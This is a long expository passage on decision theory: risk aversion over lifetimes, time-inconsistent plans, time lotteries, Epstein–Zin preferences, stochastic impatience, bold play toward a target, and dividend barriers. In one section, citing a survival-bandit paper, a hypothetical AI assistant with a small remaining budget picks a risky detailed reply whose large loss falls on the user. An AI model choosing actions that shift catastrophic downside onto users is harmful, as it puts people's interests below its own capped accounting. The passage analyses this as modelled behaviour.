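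The test works only if the agent has to consume each payoff as it arrives. If the tosses determine its income instead, a per-period agent is no longer indifferent, because it values the chance that fresh tosses give it to save in good years and spend in bad ones. The single toss reveals all the payoffs at once, and an agent may prefer to know early even if it can't use the knowledge to plan. Stanca therefore counts an agent as correlation-averse only if its dislike of persistent risk outweighs any preference for early news. The lifetime-total agent has no such preference, since its utility depends only on the final sum.

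Stanca cites experiments by Miao and Zhong (2015) and by Andersen and colleagues (2018) that found evidence for a preference closely related to correlation aversion. If these results hold up more widely, the per-period model leaves out something people care about.

The bid in the reference example resembles the single toss, because one draw fixes the payoff permanently. Suppose instead that a founder had a fresh chance p each year of earning 3 rather than nothing. At δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the lifetime-total agent's threshold would fall from 0.67 to about 0.35, while the per-period agent's would stay at 0.37. The lifetime-total agent is therefore especially cautious about risks that last, but it is not more cautious than the per-period agent about every kind of risk.

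### Growing bolder with age

A lifetime-total agent with CARA utility also changes its attitude to risk as it gets older. Suppose t periods have passed. Its utility is still 1 − exp(−αΣδᵏxₖ), with the sum running from the first period of its life, but the payoffs received so far only multiply the exponential by a constant and cannot affect its choices. What remains is

exp[−αδᵗ(xₜ + δxₜ₊₁ + δ²xₜ₊₂ + …)].

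The sum in brackets is the lifetime total of an agent that starts today. So the older agent ranks its options exactly like a newborn agent whose coefficient of risk aversion is αδᵗ instead of α.

At δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the threshold in the reference example is 0.67 at the start, 0.50 after seven periods and about 0.37 after 22, approaching the risk-neutral threshold of one third as the agent ages. The bid and the endless stream the agent would stake on it are the same at every date. The threshold falls because the stream makes up a smaller share of the lifetime total at later dates. Discounted to the first period, everything after the 22nd is only a tenth of that total, so the agent has little aversion to risking it.

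This fading coefficient is familiar from *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, introduced agents with constant risk sensitivity, meaning exponential utility, into these models. For never-ending processes, they showed how to find the best *stationary* policy, one that always responds to the same situation in the same way. They did not discount in that case, so the coefficient stayed constant.

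With discounting, the agent has to keep track of its age. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) solve the general problem by adding the agent's accumulated discounted payoffs and the weight δᵗ it gives to a current payoff to the description of its situation. With exponential utility, the agent doesn't need to track its accumulated payoffs, and the risk coefficient in the equation is multiplied by δ at each step.

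With power or logarithmic utility, Bäuerle and Rieder find that the agent needs only the ratio of its accumulated payoff to the current discount weight. Past payoffs then work like savings that grow every period. An agent that has received the secure payoff for 22 periods at δ = 0.9 has accumulated about 9, which is equivalent to about 92 when divided by the current weight of 0.098. With square-root utility, the chance of success it requires before bidding has fallen from 0.58 to 0.35. With logarithmic utility, the agent refuses every uncertain bid in its first period, but after one secure payoff it will bid if its chance of success is above 0.69, since failure can no longer reduce its lifetime total to zero. Yet the agent may have already consumed that payoff, and it is hard to see why past consumption should make the risk of future bankruptcy acceptable.

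A shorter future can also make people bolder, even if they do not discount. For an undiscounted lifetime-total agent with α = 0.1 and a fixed number of working years left, the threshold is 0.98 with 40 years to go, 0.67 with ten and 0.40 with two, because it has less at stake when fewer years remain. In *Risk Aversion and Planning Horizons*, Bommier and Rochet (2006) show more generally that risk aversion rises with the length of the horizon if an extra payoff at one date makes extra payoffs at other dates less valuable. They suggest that this may explain why people seem to put a larger share of their wealth into risky assets as they get older, though older people also differ from younger ones in many other ways.

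### Re-evaluating from each new date

The undiscounted agent with few years left never has reason to regret its plans, because its coefficient stays at α throughout, but the discounting agent can. Suppose the reference bid stays open indefinitely, with an even chance of success whenever the agent takes it, and δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 as before. A risk-neutral agent would bid immediately. The lifetime-total agent prefers to secure part of its total first and then risk the rest.

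To see how long it should wait, let s = αδᵗL, which measures the stake remaining after t periods against the agent's risk aversion. If the agent bids at that point, its expected utility is

1 − e^(−αL)[p·e^(−2s) + (1 − p)·e^s].

This is highest when s = ⅓ ln[2p/(1 − p)], or about 0.23 at p = 0.5. Since s starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each period, the best plan is to keep the secure stream for 14 periods and then bid. Because the agent can wait, it bids immediately only if its chance of success is above about 0.90, whereas it would accept 0.67 if it had to bid now or never.

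An agent that remembers its age bids after 14 periods. Suppose that it instead replans at that point as if it were the first day of its life, with the full coefficient α. It then faces the same problem as at the start and again decides to keep the stream for 14 periods before bidding. If it replans this way every 14 periods, it keeps postponing the bid and never makes it.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem *time-consistent* if the original solution is still optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. They show how this can fail with an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Every other period, an agent chooses between two gambles. The riskier one is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The riskier gamble has the higher average, 2 against 1.4. With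 δ = 0.5 and α = 1, the best plan is to take the safer gamble the first time and the riskier one every time after that.

The risk-aversion coefficient drops from 1 to 0.25 between the first choice and the second. At 1, the safer gamble has a certainty equivalent of 1.10 and the riskier one 0.68. At 0.25, the certainty equivalents are 1.26 and 1.52. An agent that restarts its calculation at each choice would take the safer gamble every time, always expecting to take the riskier one next time. Jaquette also proved that if the number of possible situations is finite, the optimal plan eventually settles into a fixed policy, because the coefficient becomes so small that shrinking it further doesn't change any choice.

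Jaquette acknowledges in the abstract that the model implies a "not sequential" interpretation of the decision process. The agent chooses a plan for its whole life once and then only carries it out. On that reading there is no inconsistency, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the optimal plan becomes stationary again if the description of the situation includes the agent's age and past payoffs. However, two agents with the same prospects and the same α may then choose differently only because one of them started earlier.

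Economists distinguish several ways an agent can deal with such a conflict. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) compares them in a model of saving and investment. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so in the example of the open bid it bids after 14 periods. A *naive* agent keeps making new plans without expecting to abandon them, and never bids. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that its later selves will refuse to bid, and chooses the best plan that they would carry out. It never bids either, because bidding today is worse than keeping the stream forever.

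On the first day, the agent values the plan to bid after 14 periods at 10.57 and the secure stream at 10. By that valuation, an agent that fails to carry out the plan loses almost 6 percent of the secure stream's value. Kubler and colleagues estimate the loss from inconsistency for a different kind of preference, using a set of asset returns calibrated to data. The loss is about 1 percent or less in most of the cases they report and about 4 percent in one, although they can also construct examples in which it is large.

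The per-period agent avoids the problem because its threshold is the same at every age, so it never has to reconsider. Agents with *recursive preferences* also avoid it, by applying the certainty equivalent one step at a time, working back from the future. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz calculate that, in Jaquette's example, such an agent plans from the start to take the safer gamble at every opportunity, and then follows that plan.

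## Uncertain dates and the separation of risk from time preference

In every bid so far, the agent knew when the prize would arrive if it arrived at all. A founder seldom knows this, because her company may take one year or nineteen to become profitable. Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a *time lottery*. The standard model of choice over time makes an odd prediction about time lotteries, and attempts to fix the model depend on whether an agent's attitude to risk can vary separately from its attitude to time.

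### Why a random date is worth more than its average

The per-period agent follows the standard model, *expected discounted utility*, which values a prize with utility u at date t at δᵗu. If u is 1 and δ is 0.9, a prize that arrives at date 10 for certain is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. An even chance of getting it at date 1 or date 19 has the same average date but is worth ½(0.90 + 0.14), or 0.52. The agent likes this gamble about as much as getting the prize at date 6 for certain.

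The reason is that each period of delay removes 10 percent of the remaining value, so early periods remove more than later ones. Getting the prize nine periods early adds 0.55 to its value, while getting it nine periods late subtracts only 0.21. The function δᵗ is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph, so the average of the prize's values at two dates is higher than its value at the average date.

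Impatient agents prefer random dates most strongly. At δ = 0.99, the gamble is as good as getting the prize for certain at date 9.6, which is barely better than getting it at date 10. At δ = 0.5, it is as good as getting the prize for certain at date 2, because nearly all the gamble's value comes from the chance of getting the prize immediately.

Uncertainty about the delay can make an agent bid when it otherwise would not. In an earlier example, an agent could give up a secure payoff of 1 per period for a chance of 10 per period, starting after ten periods. At δ = 0.7, it would not bid even if success were certain. If the delay is instead equally likely to be one period or nineteen, it bids whenever its chance of success is above 0.29. At δ = 0.9, the same uncertainty about the delay lowers the threshold from 0.29 to 0.19.

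Risk aversion doesn't change the per-period agent's choice here. The utility of the prize multiplies the value of both options and cancels, so an agent with a sharply concave utility function prefers the random date, as a risk-neutral one does. Replacing exponential discounting doesn't change this preference much either, since the other discount functions in common use are also convex. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) prove in *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* that no discount function can be concave at every date, because it would eventually fall below zero. The agent can prefer a sure date to a 50% chance each of one period earlier and one period later at only a finite number of dates.

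### What people choose

In *Time Lotteries* (2014), DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues tested the prediction on 197 subjects at the University of Pennsylvania. Each subject first answered five questions about when to receive a cash prize of $10 to $20. In every question, the two options had the same average date. The first question offered the prize in two weeks for certain, or in one week with probability 0.75 and five weeks with probability 0.25. Three questions compared a sure date with a random one, and the other two compared two random dates, one more spread out than the other. One group of subjects faced delays of up to 12 weeks and the other up to five.

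The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen question from the session. They settled any uncertainty about the payment date before the subjects left the room, so a random date did not stop anyone from planning.

| Share of subjects | Delays up to 12 weeks | Delays up to 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sure date in the opening question | 66% | 56% |
| Chose the less spread-out dates in at least three of five questions | 65% | 49% |
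| Chose them in all five questions | 12% | 3% |
| Never chose them | 3% | 10% |

The published version, *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), correctly concludes that almost all subjects violate the standard prediction, since very few chose the more random dates every time. But this is a weak test. Someone answering all five questions by tossing a coin would also violate the prediction about 97 percent of the time. The evidence that subjects prefer sure dates comes mainly from the group with long delays, because choices in the short-delay group were close to an even split.

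The stakes were also tiny. For someone who discounts at 1 percent a week, the random date in the opening question adds only about a third of a cent to the value of a $20 prize, so almost any other consideration could outweigh it.

Two further findings are harder to explain by small stakes. Longer delays should make random dates more attractive, but subjects who faced longer delays chose random dates less often. Subjects who were more averse to ordinary money gambles also chose sure dates more often, although the standard model implies no connection. DeJarnette and colleagues found similar proportions among the 82 percent of subjects whose measured discounting was convex and among the 40 percent whose choices roughly fitted expected utility theory, so neither unusual discounting nor a general failure to maximise expected utility seems to explain the choices.

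In one survey with hypothetical payoffs, most respondents preferred sure dates. In another such survey, of business owners, only about a third did. Perhaps people who mind not knowing when a venture will pay are less likely to start one.

A model can allow for a preference for sure dates by applying a second function, φ, to the discounted utility of the prize, so that the agent maximises the expected value of φ(δᵗu). DeJarnette and colleagues prove that this agent prefers sure dates exactly when φ is more concave than the logarithm. If φ is the logarithm, the value of a prize is t ln δ + ln u, which falls by the same amount with each period of delay, so the agent cares only about the average date.

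The lifetime-total agent with CARA utility can prefer either an uncertain date or a sure one with the same average date, depending on the size of the prize. At δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it prefers an even chance of date 1 or 19 to a sure date 10 if the prize is worth ten periods of secure pay, but it prefers the sure date if the prize is worth a hundred.

### Epstein–Zin preferences

The second function lets the agent's attitude to risk vary independently of its discounting and its utility from each payoff. Economists had already been looking for such a separation for other reasons. The per-period agent has a single utility function for both risk and unevenness over time, so under CRRA utility its *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, ψ, is always 1/ρ. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which the agent raises next year's consumption relative to this year's when the return on saving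 rises by 1 percent. An agent with ρ = 10 has a ψ of 0.1, so it will hardly shift consumption between years, even when it faces no risk.

Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, give two reasons for separating risk preferences from time preferences. Fitting laboratory, household and financial data requires risk aversion above 1/ψ, and there is no compelling reason why someone who dislikes gambles should also dislike an income that rises predictably.

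The model that Epstein and Zin published in 1989 handles risk and time in separate steps. It works backwards from the future, as other recursive preferences do. Let Vₜ₊₁ be the value of everything from next period onward, which may be uncertain. The agent first turns this uncertain value into a certainty equivalent, using only its risk aversion ρ:

M = [E(Vₜ₊₁^(1−ρ))]^(1/(1−ρ)).

It then combines M with this period's consumption c, using only δ and ψ:

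Vₜ = [(1 − δ)c^(1−1/ψ) + δM^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

Suppose the engineer consumes 1 this year while she sets up her company. From next year on, she will have either 3 per year from the company or 0.5 per year from a lower-paid job, with equal probability. Let δ = 0.9, ψ = 2 and ρ = 2.

A constant stream of c per year has value c in this model, so next year's value will be 3 or 0.5. With ρ = 2, the certainty equivalent of that gamble is 0.86. Combining it with this year's consumption of 1 gives (0.1 × √1 + 0.9 × √0.86)², or about 0.87. Her present job, which pays 1 per year, is worth 1, so she keeps it.

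With ρ = 0.5 and everything else the same, the certainty equivalent is 1.49 and the whole plan is worth 1.43, so she founds the company. The two versions of the engineer would make the same choice between any two riskless streams. In the second version, ρ equals 1/ψ, so the model reduces to the per-period agent's model.

If she learns the outcome before the first payoff, her threshold depends only on ρ, not on δ or ψ. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0.5, she needs a 60 percent chance of success at ρ = 2 and a 99.8 percent chance at ρ = 10. The model can therefore represent an agent that is extremely patient and extremely cautious, yet quite willing to let consumption vary over time.

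But Epstein–Zin preferences don't fully explain the time-lottery experiment. The supplement by DeJarnette and colleagues shows that an Epstein–Zin agent always prefers the random date if ρ is below 1 or below 1/ψ. The agent can prefer a sure date to an even chance of one period earlier or later only if ρ exceeds a critical value, which grows without limit as the prize shrinks. Someone who adds a $20 prize to the rest of her consumption would need enormous risk aversion to prefer the sure date.

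### Stochastic impatience

Separating risk from time also has a less obvious consequence. Dillenberger and colleagues ask which of two options an agent would choose:

- Option A: with equal probability, its consumption rises permanently by 20 percent starting today, or by 10 percent starting next year.
- Option B: with equal probability, its consumption rises permanently by 10 percent starting today, or by 20 percent starting next year.

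The options have the same raises, dates and odds, but option A pairs the larger raise with the earlier date. An agent that always prefers this pairing satisfies *stochastic impatience*. The per-period agent satisfies it whenever it prefers to get a sure payoff sooner.

A cautious agent may still have a reason to choose B. Option A contains both the best outcome, a 20 percent raise today, and the worst, a 10 percent raise next year, while B contains the two outcomes in between. If consumption is now 1 per year and δ is 0.9, the raises in A have a present value of 2.0 or 0.9, and those in B have a present value of 1.0 or 1.8. A is worth more on average, 1.45 against 1.40, but its possible values are more spread out.

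Greater patience makes the spread matter more. A's average advantage is 0.05 at every δ, because A gives the agent an even chance of an extra 0.1 for one year. But the variance of A exceeds that of B by 0.14 at δ = 0.9 and by 1.49 at δ = 0.99. A lifetime-total agent with CARA utility and the same risk aversion in both cases, α = 0.1, therefore chooses A at δ = 0.9 and B at δ = 0.99.

#### When it fails

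Dillenberger and colleagues prove that an Epstein–Zin agent satisfies stochastic impatience if and only if

1 > ρ ≥ 1/ψ or 1 < ρ ≤ 1/ψ.

So if ρ is greater than both 1 and 1/ψ, the agent chooses to have the larger raise later in at least one pair of options like A and B. Stochastic impatience also fails when ρ < 1/ψ < 1. In that case the agent likes spread, and the failure appears when the options are cuts in consumption instead of raises.

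The other main family is Hansen and Sargent's risk-sensitive preferences, in which

Vₜ = u(cₜ) − (δ/k) ln E[e^(−kVₜ₊₁)],

and a higher k means more risk aversion. Here stochastic impatience holds if and only if the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of u is at most −ln(δ)/(kδ). It always fails if u has no upper or lower limit, as with logarithmic utility. The permitted gap is 0.117/k at δ = 0.9 and only 0.010/k at δ = 0.99, so a patient agent has much less room for risk aversion before it violates the condition.

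Both results are special cases of a more general one. Suppose an agent ranks riskless streams by discounted utility and gambles by expected utility. Its preferences then amount to maximising the expected value of φ(v), where v is the discounted average of its per-period utilities u and φ is some increasing function. If u ranges from m to n, stochastic impatience holds whenever φ is no more concave than ln(v − m) and no more convex than −ln(n − v). In continuous time, this condition is also necessary. The boundary is logarithmic, as it was for time lotteries.

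DeJarnette and colleagues show that, in a very broad class of models, an agent that prefers a sure date to a random one even once must also violate stochastic impatience in at least one case. The class includes many models that depart from expected utility or exponential discounting.

### The cost of a patient, very cautious agent

Models in financial economics often have agents who are both patient and very cautious. In a well-known model of share prices by Bansal and Yaron, δ = 0.998, ρ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, and an agent with these parameters chooses option B. In every application of Epstein–Zin preferences that Dillenberger and colleagues know of, ρ is above both 1 and 1/ψ, so all of these applications violate stochastic impatience. Milder risk aversion makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With ρ = 4, δ = 0.948 and ψ = 2, for example, one occurs when the two raises are 35 and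 40 percent.

How much this matters depends on whether good sense requires stochastic impatience. In its favor, both options contain the same basic lottery, a 10 percent raise either today or next year, and differ only in which date comes with a further 10 percent. Someone who wants good things sooner should apparently want the extra raise today.

But A adds the extra raise to the luckier outcome, while B adds it to the unluckier one. An agent that cares about its life as a whole may reasonably want the extra raise in the outcome where it would otherwise be worse off, just as it might buy insurance. DeJarnette and colleagues concede that stochastic impatience may not describe people who care about this spread between outcomes. However, an experiment by Lanier and colleagues in 2020, with assets that paid at different dates, found evidence for stochastic impatience. If people satisfy stochastic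 impatience and also prefer sure dates, none of the models in DeJarnette and colleagues' broad class can describe them.

One way to keep both is to reverse the order of the calculation. In a model that Selden proposed in 1978, the agent finds a certainty equivalent for each date separately, then discounts and adds. For example, an agent might have no other consumption, apply square-root utility to risk and add up the discounted certainty equivalents. It values an even chance of a prize at a given date at a quarter of the prize. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 1 that is equally likely to arrive at date 1 or date 19 is worth 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.14), or about 0.26. The same prize is worth 0.35 if it is certain to arrive at date 10, so the agent prefers the certain date. It also prefers to pair the larger prize with the earlier date.

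Judging each date on its own also has drawbacks. An agent that does this is indifferent between a single coin toss that fixes its outcome for life and a fresh toss every period, so it lacks the extra caution about lasting risks that made the lifetime-total agent refuse bids. Several economists have also objected that such an agent may not carry out its own plans.

Dillenberger and colleagues suggest another reply, to assume less risk aversion and explain cautious behaviour in other ways. Investors may avoid shares because they dislike gambles with unknown odds, underestimate returns, pay little attention or stick with what they already own. None of these need affect how they choose between lotteries with known odds, so a model could include them and keep ρ close to 1/ψ. Similarly, the engineer may keep her job because she doesn't know her chance of success. An observer who modelled her as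 knowing the odds would overestimate her risk aversion.

### Early news and lasting risks

In the Epstein–Zin model, an agent's risk aversion ρ and elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ also determine whether it prefers to learn its future payoffs early. It does if ρ is above 1/ψ, and this preference works against its dislike of a bid that fixes its payoffs for life.

Stanca shows when an agent, on balance, dislikes lasting risk, an attitude called correlation aversion. The result applies to recursive preferences in which the agent's value is this period's utility plus δφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]), where φ again captures its attitude to risk. For an agent that prefers early news at every value of δ, correlation aversion is equivalent to φ having *increasing relative risk aversion*. That is, −xφ″(x)/φ′(x), the aversion to gambles over a given share of the future value x, never falls as x rises.

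The condition limits how much the agent would give up for news it cannot act on. Epstein–Zin preferences meet it because the relative risk aversion of their φ is constant, and so never falls. An Epstein–Zin agent that wants early news therefore still prefers a series of separate risks to a single risk that lasts.

To measure this preference, Stanca defines a *persistence premium*, the amount an agent would give up to make its risks stop persisting. With parameters common in financial economics, the premium is unreasonably high given existing experimental evidence. Stanca attributes this to how Epstein–Zin preferences still tie risk aversion to the taste for early news. A more flexible φ that partly separates them can produce about the same correlation aversion with less risk aversion. If that is right, an agent may refuse an all-or-nothing bid mainly because the outcome would last for life,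 and still accept ordinary gambles fairly readily.

### Whether risk aversion and impatience go together in people

In the per-period model with CRRA utility, ψ equals 1/ρ, so people who are more averse to risk are less willing to shift consumption between years. Dillenberger and colleagues report that Barsky and colleagues measured both attitudes in a cross-section of American households in 1997 and found them uncorrelated. Measurement error pushes any correlation towards zero, so the two may still be related, but this result is far from the exact link that the model requires. The result also concerns tolerance for uneven consumption, which is different from impatience.

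Among the 197 subjects at Pennsylvania, those more averse to ordinary gambles tended to choose sure dates more often, and the correlation was significant. The convexity of a subject's discounting should have made random dates attractive, but it was generally uncorrelated with these choices. People's attitude to an uncertain date thus seems more closely related to their attitude to risk than to how they discount.

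Impatience is difficult to measure separately from risk, because a payment today is certain and a promised one may never arrive. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, varied the risk attached to payments at different dates. Expected discounted utility predicted choices well when the payments were risky but failed sharply once some were certain. Neither hyperbolic discounting nor a preference for learning outcomes early could explain the failure, which seemed to come from a direct preference for certainty.

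Even without such a preference, a risk-averse person can look impatient. Suppose two people do not discount at all, but each suspects a 10 percent chance that a promised $100 will never arrive. The risk-neutral one would accept as little as $90 today instead, and the other, with square-root utility, as little as $81. A researcher who ignored their doubts would conclude that the risk-averse person was about twice as impatient. The researcher would then find a correlation between risk aversion and impatience, even though the two people differ only in their attitude to risk.

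## Targets, deadlines and ruin: boldness that comes from circumstances

Observers can misread boldness as easily as they can misread impatience. Suppose a woman takes her last $100 to a roulette table and puts it all on red. She may enjoy gambling, or she may owe $200 tonight to someone who will hurt her unless she pays in full. If she owes the money, the bet may be the safest thing she can do. She cares only about her chance of having $200 by the end of the evening, so leaving with $150 is no better than leaving with nothing.

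### Reaching a target before going broke

A gambler with x dollars bets until she has either N dollars or nothing. Every bet pays even money, and she wins it with probability p. She may stake any amount she has, though she never needs to stake more than she is short of N. Dubins and Savage solved this problem in *How to Gamble If You Must*. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2014), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, give the solution for stakes in whole dollars. If p is one half or less, she should play *boldly*, always staking the most she can use. If p is one half or more, she should play *timidly*, staking $1 every time. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits the result on timid play to a later proof by Ross.

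Both halves of the result follow the same logic. A bet changes the gambler's money by (2p − 1) times the stake on average. She ends with either N or nothing, so her expected final amount is N times her chance of success. Therefore

chance of success = [x + (2p − 1) × expected total staked] / N.

If the odds are against her, 2p − 1 is negative and every dollar she stakes lowers her chance, so she should stake as little in total as possible by making a few large bets. If the odds favour her, every dollar staked raises her chance, and small bets keep her in the game longest. At p = ½ all strategies are equally good. The formula does not prove that bold play minimises the total staked, and Dubins and Savage needed a longer argument for that.

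On an American roulette wheel, red wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who needs to turn $100 into $200 succeeds 47 percent of the time with a single $100 bet and 26 percent of the time with $10 bets. With $1 bets, her chance is about one in 38,000, because she would stake about $1,900 on average and lose about 5 cents of each dollar staked, which adds up to almost all of her $100.

An agent that was risk-neutral over money would do the opposite in both games. It would refuse to play roulette, and it would stake everything it had on every round at p = 0.6, where each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. So a target can make an agent either bolder or more cautious than risk neutrality would.

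### When time is short

Timid play can take a very long time. Ekhad and Zeilberger compare strategies for turning $100 into $200 at p = 0.6:

| Strategy | Chance of success | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 60% | 1 |
| About a tenth of current money each time | 99.988% | 45 |
| The same, but bold from $160 upwards | 99.987% | 44 |
| $1 each time | almost 100% | 500 |

Staking a tenth of one's money instead of a dollar saves about 455 rounds and adds roughly a one in 8,000 risk of failure. Staking a fixed share is a form of Kelly betting, which is justified differently when there is no target.

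With a firm deadline, the gambler can find the best stake by working backwards. Let f(i, T) be her best chance of success with i dollars and T rounds left. Then

f(i, T) = the maximum over stakes s of p·f(i + s, T − 1) + (1 − p)·f(i − s, T − 1).

With one round left and $100 in hand, she has to stake everything, and her chance of reaching the target is 60 percent. A second round does not improve it. With three rounds she should start by staking $50, which lets her reach the target by winning any two of the three, and her chance rises to 64.8 percent. With 45 rounds, and stakes that need not be whole dollars, she should start with about $12. She then reaches the target if she wins at least 23 rounds, which has a probability of about 91 percent. Her money and odds are the same in each case, so her first stake falls from 100 percent of her money to about 12 percent only because she has more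 rounds left.

When the odds are favourable, impatience makes larger bets more attractive, much as a deadline does. Suppose reaching the target on the nth bet is worth δⁿ. At δ = 0.99, a single bold bet is worth 0.59, the one-tenth strategy about 0.7, and $1 stakes 0.01. At δ = 0.95, the bold bet is worth 0.57 and the one-tenth strategy about a quarter.

When the odds are unfavourable, bold play is both fast and the safest strategy, so the gambler doesn't have to trade speed against safety. Schweinsberg reports a proof by Klugman that bold play remains optimal at every discount factor. Chen proved that it also remains optimal under inflation, where the target grows by a fixed percentage with each bet.

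These proofs apply to even-money bets. If a winning bet pays some other multiple of the stake, bold play is not optimal for some unfavourable games and discount factors. It can also be suboptimal if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

A limit on stakes can also make bold play slightly worse than the best strategy. Suppose a gambler has $49, needs $100 and may stake at most $30. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row will take her only to $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins will take her to exactly $100. If wins are rare enough, needing three instead of four matters most, so she should stake less than the maximum, though $1 stakes would still be a bad idea. Bold play remains optimal if the limit is exactly a third of the target, or a quarter, a fifth and so on. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational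 fraction of the target, a slightly smaller stake is always better at some amount of money, however slightly the odds are against the gambler.

### Small budgets near the end

The gambler has a target to reach, but Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that a floor alone can have similar effects. Their agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over a fixed number of rounds. Rewards add to its budget, losses reduce it, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. A bandit problem that can end early in this way is called a *survival bandit*.

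In their example, an AI assistant is helping a user who will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant has three possible replies:

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | Average | Average counted by the assistant in the last round, with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
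| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But an assistant with a budget of 10 cannot lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 looks no worse to it than a loss of 20. In the last round, it therefore gives the very detailed answer, which is less likely to go wrong but has a far worse outcome if it does. Economists call this cap on losses *limited liability*, and it also tempts the owners of a nearly bankrupt company to gamble with their creditors' money.

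Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and on how many rounds remain. With a small enough budget near the end, it can choose by the good outcomes and ignore how bad the others are. They call this risk-seeking, although the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards. With a small budget and many rounds ahead, it chooses the action most likely to keep it going, provided that action improves its chance of survival by enough. They argue informally that the improvement needed usually shrinks as the horizon lengthens. With a large enough budget, it takes the action with the highest average reward, and the budget needed for this falls as the end approaches.

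One sentence in the paper associates both large budgets and long horizons with risk aversion. The theorems support this only when the horizon is long and the budget is small, because an agent with a large budget is risk-neutral.

In the assistant's case, the switch from risky to safe replies at low budgets comes somewhere between 100 and 200 remaining rounds, because the risk of ruin puts more reward at stake when more rounds are left. With a budget of 10, the assistant must get just above 20 to survive a loss of 20. It can ask for more detail eleven times, which gives up about 60 in reward, or give one very detailed answer, which has a 5 percent chance of losing all future reward. At roughly 7 per round, the expected loss from that risk is about 35 with 100 rounds left and 70 with 200.

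The user may suffer the whole loss of 100 even though the assistant does not. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, since it would still count only its remaining 10. Raising the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9 would make the assistant ask for more detail instead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee such a remedy only if the agent has an alternative whose possible outcomes do not overlap with those of the harmful action. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and chooses perfectly, which real systems do not.

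### An owner who goes bankrupt for certain

The owner of a firm with no final round has a lasting reason to be careful, because the firm always has a future to protect. In 1957 de Finetti asked how much such an owner should take out as dividends and how much she should leave in the firm as a reserve against losses, given that the firm closes when the reserve runs out. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) states her objective as maximizing the expected sum of discounted dividends until ruin, which makes her risk-neutral over that discounted total.

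Suppose the firm gains 1 each period with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. The best policy is a *barrier*, which means paying no dividends while the reserve is below some level b and paying out any excess above b. Each extra unit of reserve delays a dividend but makes ruin less likely. The delay costs about the same for every unit, but the added protection shrinks quickly, since the chance of a run of losses long enough to empty the reserve falls by about a third with each unit. Beyond some point, the owner gains more by taking another unit as a dividend than by keeping it in reserve.

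| δ | Best reserve | Average number of periods until bankruptcy, from a full reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 517 |
| 0.999 | 21 | about 75,000 |

At δ = 0.8, the owner would pay out the firm's entire reserve at once. Bandini, De Angelis and colleagues find the same pattern when the interest rate varies over time. The higher the current rate, the smaller the reserve the owner should keep.

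A patient owner keeps more money in the firm, yet she too goes bankrupt with probability one. Her reserve never rises above the barrier, so a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and such a run eventually comes. If the owner with δ = 0.99 instead left all the profits in the firm, a reserve of 9 would give it a 97 percent chance of lasting forever, but she would never receive a dividend.

Below the barrier, this risk-neutral owner can look risk-averse. At δ = 0.99, a firm with a reserve of 2 is worth 9.1 to her. If she had to accept a fair coin toss that would either add 1 to the reserve or remove 1, the firm would be worth 8.5 to her on average, so she would pay to avoid the toss. Gerber and Shiu observe in *Optimal Dividends* that, up to the best barrier, expected discounted dividends as a function of the reserve have the properties of a risk-averse utility function. Someone who saw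 her turn down fair gambles could not tell whether she disliked risk or only wanted to keep the firm alive.

*Risk vs. Profit-Potential* (Radner and Shepp, 1996) also lets the owner choose how the firm operates, and riskier methods earn more on average. She takes more risk as the reserve grows. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reports that she acts as if only survival mattered when the reserve is near zero, and picks the highest average return when it is near the barrier, even if that return is very volatile.

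The assistant with a small budget in its last round did the reverse. It had no later rounds to protect, and its losses could exceed its budget. In Dutta and Radner's model, the reserve moves continuously and stops at exactly zero, so the owner bears every loss in full.

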